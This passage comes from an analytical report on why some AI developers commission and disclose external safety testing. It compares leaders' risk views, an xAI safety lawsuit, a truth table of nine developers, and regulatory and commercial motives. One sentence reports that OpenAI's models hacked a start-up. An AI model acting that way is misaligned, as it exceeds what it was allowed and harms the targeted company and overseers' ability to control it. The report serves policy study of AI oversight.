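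Meta did put a new person, Wang, in charge of AI. Three months before he joined, he co-wrote a paper arguing that superintelligence was a matter of national security and could help rogue actors attack critical infrastructure. If his views matter more than Zuckerberg's, Meta's case supports the hypothesis that leaders' views on AI risk explain who tests. But Wang had also run Scale AI, an evaluator, so he may have favored outside testing because he was used to it. He also said in 2026 that people wouldn't choose Meta's personal AI if the company built it irresponsibly, which is a commercial reason to be careful and could lead him to want testers even if he didn't expect a catastrophe.

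Google has a similar split. Hassabis regularly discusses extreme risks, while Sundar Pichai, who runs the parent company, said at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that the biggest risk "could be missing out". Google DeepMind tends to name testers but only summarise their findings, which could be a compromise between the two men's views or unrelated to them.

The hypothesis therefore needs to specify in advance which leader counts. Otherwise anyone defending it can pick whichever executive matches the company's behaviour.

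### Why a worried leader might not invite testers

A leader can fear AI and still doubt that testing does much good. Musk testified that the path to safety was to free AI's builders from the need to make money. Asked about OpenAI's safety protocols, he said that a company seeking profit couldn't be safe. If safety depends on the builders' motives, an evaluator's report on a finished model is of little use. But xAI also seeks profit, as Musk acknowledged on the stand, so by his own reasoning it needs checking as much as OpenAI does.

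Musk may also trust his own engineers more than outsiders. After former employees criticised xAI's approach to safety, he wrote that "everyone's job is safety", CryptoRank reported. He said Tesla and SpaceX made the safest cars and rockets without a large safety department, and that separate safety departments were often "fake" and meant to reassure outsiders. He was talking about internal teams, but someone who thinks those are for show might think the same of commissioned tests. His comparison leaves out that US regulators crash-test new cars and license rocket launches.

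This explanation would be more convincing if xAI had a strong safety operation of its own. The Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there by June 2026. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* repeats a former employee's claim that there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company". That is an exaggeration, since xAI has published results from its own safety tests, but it gives little reason to think that xAI skips external testing because its internal testing is so good.

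Leaders may also think the danger lies in future models. That could explain why Zhang Peng signed the statement on superintelligence even though Z.ai said it commissioned no independent tests of GLM-5, which is far from superintelligent. This explanation fits Musk less well now than it did in 2024, because in September 2026 he said the danger of AI was "very significant at this point", according to Legum. However, he was responding to warnings by staff at Anthropic and OpenAI about those companies' models, not to anything he had seen in Grok.

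Fear of AI can even be a reason to hurry. A leader who expects a rival to build superintelligence soon and handle it badly may decide that getting there first matters more than a few weeks of testing. Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) quotes Musk telling xAI's staff in February 2026 that "what matters is velocity and acceleration". He didn't connect this to AI risk, so commercial competition could explain the remark just as well.

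### Did xAI's managers ignore Musk?

A leader's concern might have no effect if subordinates can disregard it. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, makes roughly this claim in a lawsuit he filed in June 2026. eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns, Lawsuit Claims* (2026) says Kim joined in 2024 and later led research tooling for Grok. He says xAI pushed him out in September 2025, just before he was due to present safety findings to the company's leaders.

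According to TechCrunch's *xAI fired an engineer who raised alarms about Grok safety* (2026), Kim's complaint says that Musk directed xAI to follow the law and set up proper safety testing, but that co-founder Jimmy Ba ignored him. Ba allegedly told Kim that "AI will kill us all anyway" and said he would rather release an unsafe model than one that performed badly. The complaint also says that in August 2025 Ba misrepresented a coding model, Grok Code 1, to avoid testing required by EU law, until Musk intervened. It is unclear whether that testing would have involved outsiders.

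No court has tested these claims, and xAI and SpaceX did not immediately comment on them. Kim is seeking damages, and his lawyers may have had tactical reasons to spare Musk. Shortly before he sued, Kim became president of the Center for AI Safety. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, has advised xAI.

Other former employees give a different account. The Decoder reports that one said Musk pushed to make Grok less restricted because he saw safety measures as censorship. Both accounts could be true, since Musk might dislike refusals on political or sexual subjects and still want tests for weapons risks. These former employees were also describing the company in early 2026, several months after Kim had left.

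Ba led both research and safety at xAI until he left in February 2026, according to Fortune (2026). His departure allows a rough check, because outside testing should have increased afterwards if he was the main obstacle to it. Consistent with this, Grok 4.20 came out within two months with more outside safety work on record than any earlier Grok. But xAI disclosed none for Grok 4.5 in July, so Ba's influence explains at most part of xAI's record.

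### Do public statements show what leaders believe?

Savitt suggested in court that Musk worried more about safety whenever someone else controlled AI. Musk's recent remarks do vary a good deal. In July 2026, between the courtroom warning and the one in September, his advice on AI was to "enjoy the ride", in an interview covered by The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026). He gave the interview the day before OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked a start-up.

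Some of Musk's actions do suggest that his concern is sincere. He first warned about AI before he had an AI company to promote. He also personally supported SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on AI safety, while xAI stayed largely silent on policy. His support for a bill that could have restricted his own company is better evidence of his beliefs than a frightening estimate given in an interview.

Warnings can also serve a company's interests. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the reaction to a post in which Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Many people took the post for a blunder or fear marketing, because Anthropic was weeks away from going public. Axios noted that prominent figures in AI had been giving similar estimates for years, which counts against the marketing theory.

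The Institute concluded in its 2026 index that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI do less on safety than their rhetoric suggests, and that companies' stated commitments are an unreliable guide to what they do. It based this more on commercial behaviour and lobbying than on testing, and two of the three companies do use outside testers. The finding is therefore a good reason to distrust leaders' statements in general, but it is not direct evidence that leaders who worry about AI risk test no more than others.

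Amodei's warnings about AI risk became sharper in early 2026, while Anthropic weakened its safety commitments. In February the company replaced binding promises in its safety framework, including one about pausing development, with recommendations for the whole industry that it didn't commit to following alone.

Dismissing every statement that doesn't fit the hypothesis as insincere would be a mistake, because it would make the hypothesis impossible to disprove. If we discount Musk's warnings because xAI discloses little testing, we are judging leaders' beliefs by the behavior those beliefs are supposed to explain.

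### What could separate these explanations

Internal records would help most, because the explanations predict different things about how a company turned testers down.

| Explanation | What internal records would show |
|---|---|
| The leader doubts that tests are useful | Proposals for outside tests, rejected because the leader expected to learn little |
| The leader trusts the company's own staff | Rejections that point to internal results, and generous budgets for internal testing |
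| The leader thinks the danger lies in future models | Plans to bring in testers once a model reaches a certain level of ability |
| The leader wants to win the race | Private worry about AI, combined with orders not to delay a launch |
| Managers ignore the leader | Instructions to arrange tests that nobody carried out |
| The leader isn't really worried | Private risk estimates far below the public ones |

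Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI shows what such records can reveal. The court saw emails, texts and the diary of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In January 2018 Brockman wrote to his co-founders that "our fiduciary duty should be to humanity". A few weeks later he asked in his diary, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He may have meant both, but a public statement, or even an email to colleagues, would have shown only one of his motives.

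Kim's case could produce similar evidence about xAI if it gets far enough. The most useful documents would be Musk's instructions on safety testing, Ba's replies, and messages about what happened with Grok Code 1. Kim's unfinished presentation might show whether anyone had proposed outside testers. Former xAI safety staff could say who chose the anonymous evaluators and who decided not to name them. The evaluators could confirm what access they had, if their contracts allow it.

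These records would cover only one company. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral face no publicly known comparable lawsuit over their safety testing, so their leaders' reasons may stay private much longer.

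## What does the comparison say about why other developers commission testing?

Developers often commission outside tests that no law requires. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the benefits may therefore outweigh the costs. That could be true for OpenAI but not for Mistral, so an explanation has to account for why the balance differs between companies.

Leaders' fear of AI doesn't reliably predict which companies commission external tests, but there are at least ten other possible explanations. Each implies that certain developers shouldn't commission tests. For example, if companies commission tests to reassure business customers, a company with few business customers shouldn't commission them. Checking these predictions against the nine developers in the AI Safety Index can rule out some explanations but can't prove any of them, because different motives often predict the same behaviour.

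### How the comparison works

The features that xAI and Anthropic share don't, even together, guarantee that a developer will name outside testers. Both companies are American, keep the weights of their leading models private and have chief executives who warn that AI could be catastrophic. Both were also among the four companies that won Pentagon contracts in July 2025 (Albon, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, 2025). Yet Anthropic named UK AISI as a tester of Claude Opus 4.7, while xAI's card for Grok 4.1 mentioned no outside testers.

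The comparison doesn't show why the two companies differ on external testing, because they differ in many other ways too. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that it began as a safety research lab, and listed several safety teams. The Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. Anthropic's origins or the difference in safety teams could matter, as could something unknown outside the companies.

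Following one company over time holds more factors constant than comparing different companies. Meta had the same chief executive, the same home country and vast resources when it released Llama 4 and when it released Muse Spark, so none of these alone can explain why it began to name testers. But too much else changed at Meta in the same year to isolate the cause.

Z.ai changed less. It published the weights of both GLM-4.6 and GLM-5, but it reported tests by a state institute for the earlier model and no commissioned tests for the later one. If its practice really changed, neither its country nor its open weights can have caused the change, since both stayed the same. Z.ai may also just have read the survey question differently for the two models.

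xAI reported outside safety work for Grok 4.20 in April 2026, none for Grok 4.5 in July, and some again for Grok 4.6 in August. Elon Musk ran the company throughout, and its leading models stayed closed. An explanation based on what kind of company xAI is can't account for differences between models released weeks apart. They must come from decisions about individual releases, or from carelessness in writing the cards.

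### Four conditions and nine developers

Social scientists sometimes use a truth table to compare a small number of cases. Each row is a case, the last column gives the outcome, and the other columns record whether each condition is present. If two rows have the same conditions but different outcomes, they contradict each other, and something missing from the table must affect the outcome.

The table below uses four conditions and the models in the 2026 index. A developer has "large government business" if it has won a major government contract for its own AI models or gets a substantial share of its revenue from governments. The leader column records public statements, which may not match private beliefs.

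| Developer | Closed weights | US or UK base | Large government business | Leader voices serious concern about AI risk | Named testers, with findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Alibaba | Yes | No | Unclear | No | No |
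| Z.ai | No | No | Unclear | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | No | No | Unclear | No | No |
| Mistral | No | No | Yes | No | No |

Several entries needed a judgement. Meta lets US agencies and allied governments use its Llama models and is working with the arms maker Anduril on headsets for soldiers, but the Future of Life Institute lists no contract for Meta's own models like those Meta's competitors have with the Pentagon. US officials have alleged that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai have military ties. Alibaba and Z.ai deny this, DeepSeek has not responded, and it is unclear how much any of them sells to the Chinese state. Meta's leader entry is based on Mark Zuckerberg's views and would change to "Yes" if it were based on Alexandr Wang's.

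xAI contradicts Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All four developers meet every condition, but only three named testers for the model in the index. The conditions are therefore not sufficient, even in combination. Meta did name testers without large government business or, on Zuckerberg's record, a worried leader, so a developer doesn't need either of those to do it.

The other two conditions, closed weights and a US or UK base, fit the table better, since all four developers that named testers meet both. It's hard to tell which matters more, because they nearly always occur together. Alibaba is the only developer in the table that meets just one. It keeps the weights of Qwen 3.5 Max private, is based in China, and disclosed no outside testing, which is slight evidence that country matters more. The table has no US or UK developer with open weights, but Meta was one in 2025 with Llama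 4, and it said nothing about outside testing.

Four yes-or-no conditions can combine in 16 ways, and these nine developers cover at most six of them, so most of the possible comparisons can't be made.

With so few cases, a pattern can easily appear by chance. Suppose someone wrote the nine names on slips of paper and drew four at random to be the developers that name testers. There are 126 possible draws. In five of them, all four names would belong to the five developers with a US or UK base:

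*5 ÷ 126 ≈ 4%*

The same calculation for the six developers with closed weights gives 15 ÷ 126, or about 12%. The 4% figure for country is weaker evidence than it looks, because country is not the only explanation people have proposed. If ten unrelated explanations each had a 4% chance of fitting this well by luck, at least one would do so about a third of the time. The real explanations overlap, so the true figure would differ.

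The contradiction also depends on which Grok model represents xAI. If the outcome were "reported any outside safety testing" and Grok 4.20 replaced Grok 4.1, xAI would match the other American developers. The contradiction would disappear, and all nine companies would divide exactly by country. Using Grok 4.5 instead would bring the contradiction back.

### What a developer might gain from testing

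Developers may hire outsiders to do things their own staff can't, but this doesn't predict which developers commission tests. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy (2025)* argues that third parties offer far more people and a wider range of backgrounds than a developer has, as well as independence. If missing expertise were the main reason for testing, developers with large safety teams would need outsiders least. But OpenAI told the Institute about safety work ranging from interpretability to dangerous-capability tests, and it still brought in five organisations for GPT-5.5. Z.ai reported a safety centre with ten or more technical staff and commissioned nobody. Expertise may still influence which tests a developer wants. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, coordinated and helped to pay for a randomised trial in which Panoplia Laboratories measured whether models such as Gemini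 2.5 Pro helped novices with real laboratory work. Few AI companies could run such a trial themselves.

Reassuring business customers is another plausible motive, but it fails as a general explanation. Brundage and colleagues argue that users, investors and insurers all need reliable ways to check what developers promise. If business customers were the main reason to test, a developer that sells little to businesses would have little reason to do so, yet Meta published detailed outside findings on Muse Spark when the model mainly ran Meta's own consumer assistant. Alibaba Cloud and Mistral do sell to businesses, and Mistral announced a five-year partnership with Airbus in May 2026, but neither has disclosed any outside safety testing. Some customers may ask for test results in private. However, Brundage and colleagues also want governments to require audits when they buy AI, which would be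 less necessary if large buyers already insisted on them.

If developers commission outside tests to stay in good standing with governments, those with little government business should skip the tests, and a developer that falls out of favour should lose interest in them. Mistral gets 10% to 15% of its revenue from defence and has disclosed no outside tests. In February 2026 Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for a contract covering "any lawful use" of its models, because it wanted to rule out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In March the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a term previously used only for foreign entities, and told commanders to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Anthropic sued. It still had outsiders test Opus 4.7 that spring, and the tester it named was a British government institute.

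Good standing partly explains why developers commission testing, and it is a better explanation for tests that the US government itself wants. In July 2026 the government was negotiating voluntary standards for releasing advanced models (Stan, 2026, *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*). On 6 December, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI's owner, SpaceX, would hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. It is unclear whether these auditors will test models before release. Politics may also affect the government's own testers. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the Commerce Department's AI centre (CAISI, which now appears to have a longer name) had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A developer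 that cooperates with such a body may be seeking a safety test, political goodwill or both.

If developers commissioned testing because they feared lawsuits, those with little exposure to American courts wouldn't test. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral fit that explanation. xAI doesn't, since three teenagers brought a class action against it in March 2026 over sexualised images and it still reported no outside safety tests of Grok 4.5 that July. The lawsuits also mostly concern different harms from the tests. Families have sued OpenAI and Google over deaths that they blame on chatbots, and a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about safety and endangering children. Outside testers mostly check whether models will help with weapons, hacking and deception, with exceptions such as Microsoft's tests of GPT-5 for psychological and social harms. A test could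 help a developer show that it took care, but a bad result could help the person suing. The explanation can't be tested on the public record, because only the companies' legal advice would show which possibility influenced them.

### Rules, rivals and staff

A developer might test voluntarily so that legislators see no need to make testing compulsory. A developer with that motive would probably oppose laws that require testing. OpenAI did so in 2024, when it argued that California's SB 1047, whose requirements included third-party evaluations, would hinder innovation. Its co-founder Greg Brockman later helped to found Leading the Future, a political group that has raised more than $125 million and opposes rules such as mandatory safety testing before release. OpenAI says it doesn't directly fund such groups. A trade association that includes Google and Meta opposed Illinois's SB 315, which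 requires yearly audits. But OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law, and Anthropic endorsed both that law and California's SB 53, which companies trying to avoid regulation would be unlikely to do.

Developers may also commission testing to prepare for regulation, an explanation that partly fits the evidence. If this were their motive, the developers most exposed to new rules should test first. Mistral has its headquarters in the European Union and signed the code of practice that calls for independent evaluators, but it has disclosed none. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to US government testing in August 2024, well over a year before California's disclosure law took effect. Upcoming rules could still have encouraged Meta, which named its testers three months after that law took effect.

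Companies might also test because their competitors have promised to. The Seoul commitments don't explain the difference well, since xAI, Z.ai and Mistral signed them too but did not name testers. Signing the Frontier Model Forum's agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities matches the outcome far better. Of the nine developers, the Institute lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta as signatories, and these are the four that named testers. Four developers picked at random from the nine would have a 1 in 126 chance of matching exactly.

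However, the Forum announced the agreement in 2025, and late that year Meta still had no outside testing of Llama 4 on record. The agreement also concerns sharing information, not commissioning tests, so it may simply attract companies that already cooperate on safety. Formal promises to test are often weak too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks (2025)* gave one framework, whose wording matches OpenAI's, a score of 25% for having third parties replicate its evaluations. The developer had promised outside tests of its safeguards only if it judged them warranted and good testers were available. In practice, OpenAI has used outside testers much more than that wording requires. Competitors' promises therefore partly explain why developers commission testing, but competitors' habits may explain it better.

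If developers commission outside testing because of pressure from staff, those without outspoken employees shouldn't commission it. One rough measure of outspokenness is how many employees signed the October 2025 statement on superintelligence. The Institute counted six at Anthropic, five at Google DeepMind and four at OpenAI. It found none at Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral, and at Z.ai only the chief executive had signed. Except for Meta, this measure correctly separates the developers that commission testing from those that don't. But a handful of signatures is weak evidence about a company with thousands of employees, and the statement wasn't about testing.

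Staff pressure partly fits as an explanation, but outspoken staff don't always get their way. In April 2026 about 600 Google employees, many of them from DeepMind, urged the company not to deepen its work with the Pentagon. By 1 May, Google had reportedly agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks. Companies with many safety researchers may also have both more signatories and more contacts among outside evaluators, so the two could go together even if staff never pressed for testing.

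### Size, weights and country

If the burden of testing decides whether developers commission it, small developers should be the ones that skip it, and the comparison partly fits this explanation. Mistral, DeepSeek and Z.ai, which are much smaller than Google or Meta, named no testers for the models in the table. But Alibaba and xAI have the money and staff and didn't name any either, so size may well make testing more likely, but it clearly isn't enough to ensure it.

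Open weights could make a developer less interested in testing before release, because outsiders can test the model later without the developer's help. All three open-weight developers in the table match this prediction. But closed weights don't guarantee disclosure. Alibaba publishes the weights of many smaller Qwen models but keeps its flagship closed, and it still hasn't named a tester.

Outsiders did test Llama 2 and, by Z.ai's account, GLM-4.6 before release, so open weights don't make such testing impossible. Weights partly fit.

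Country matches the table best of the three, with xAI as the only exception. If country explains the difference, something about being based in the US or Britain must encourage testing. Both governments have institutes that test unreleased models, and many of the private evaluators that developers name are American or British. Chinese developers have to satisfy a state review instead, and may see little point in a second examination. Relations with Washington could also make outside testing harder to arrange. The US put Z.ai on its Entity List in January 2025, so suppliers need a licence to export controlled American technology to the company. That might make an American evaluator wary of working with Z.ai, though there is no evidence that Z.ai has tried to hire one.

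Mistral is harder to explain by country, because a French company faces no such barrier and has British evaluators close by. Country also can't explain why Meta was silent about external testing for Llama 4 but open about it for Muse Spark. Country partly fits the pattern, but the reason for the pattern is still unclear.

### Do the others test less, or only say less?

All of these verdicts concern what developers disclosed. If every developer commissioned the same tests but only some disclosed them, the truth table would explain only the differences in disclosure.

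The economic theory of voluntary disclosure suggests that a developer with a reassuring outside test would tell people about it. Suppose a few companies can each prove how good their product is. The company with the best result publishes it. Customers then assume that the silent companies are worse, so the next best publishes too, and so on until only the worst has any reason to keep quiet. Economists call this unravelling.

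The theory holds only if disclosure is easy and believable, and if customers notice silence and react to it. Naming a tester takes very little effort, and the tester could object to a false claim. But customers and investors haven't visibly punished developers for saying nothing, so the pressure to disclose is weak. A silent developer could therefore have good results that it hasn't published. It is unclear whether anyone has tested the theory on AI developers.

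How much can be inferred when a company doesn't name an outside safety tester also depends on what else it publishes. Mistral has said almost nothing about any safety testing of Mistral Large 3, internal or external, so the lack of a named outside tester adds little information. The Grok 4.5 card describes both xAI's own safety tests and outside companies' tests of other abilities, so the lack of a named outside safety tester makes it more likely that there was none.

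The five developers without named testers in the table probably don't all belong in the same group. xAI says it has given outsiders access to several models. If so, it differs from OpenAI on those models mainly in what it tells the public. xAI told the Institute that outside tests of Grok 4 had finished before the model was in broad use inside the company, which OpenAI could not say of GPT-5. If that unverified account is accurate, xAI did better on this point than OpenAI, even though OpenAI has nine named testers and xAI has almost no public record of outside testing.

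Z.ai said it had commissioned no independent tests of GLM-5, so it differs from developers that commission testing, at least for that model. METR tested DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models without the companies' involvement, though other evaluators might have worked on their behalf. Nothing comparable is known about Mistral.

The models' behaviour can't settle the question either. AIR-Bench, a set of 5,694 prompts based on government regulations and company policies, measures how often a model refuses requests that it should refuse. In results the Institute collected in May 2026, Z.ai's GLM 5.1 scored 94%, GPT-5.5 scored 93% and Mistral Large 3 scored 40%. GLM 5.1 is closely related to the model for which Z.ai commissioned no outside tests, yet it did as well as GPT-5.5, which five organisations had examined. The scores therefore don't show whether a developer secretly commissioned outside testing.

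Government testing is widening the gap between testing and disclosure, even for developers that usually name their testers. Tucker (2026) reported in August, in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, that many details of the new US process were confidential, so CAISI could have tested Grok 4.5 without the public learning of it.
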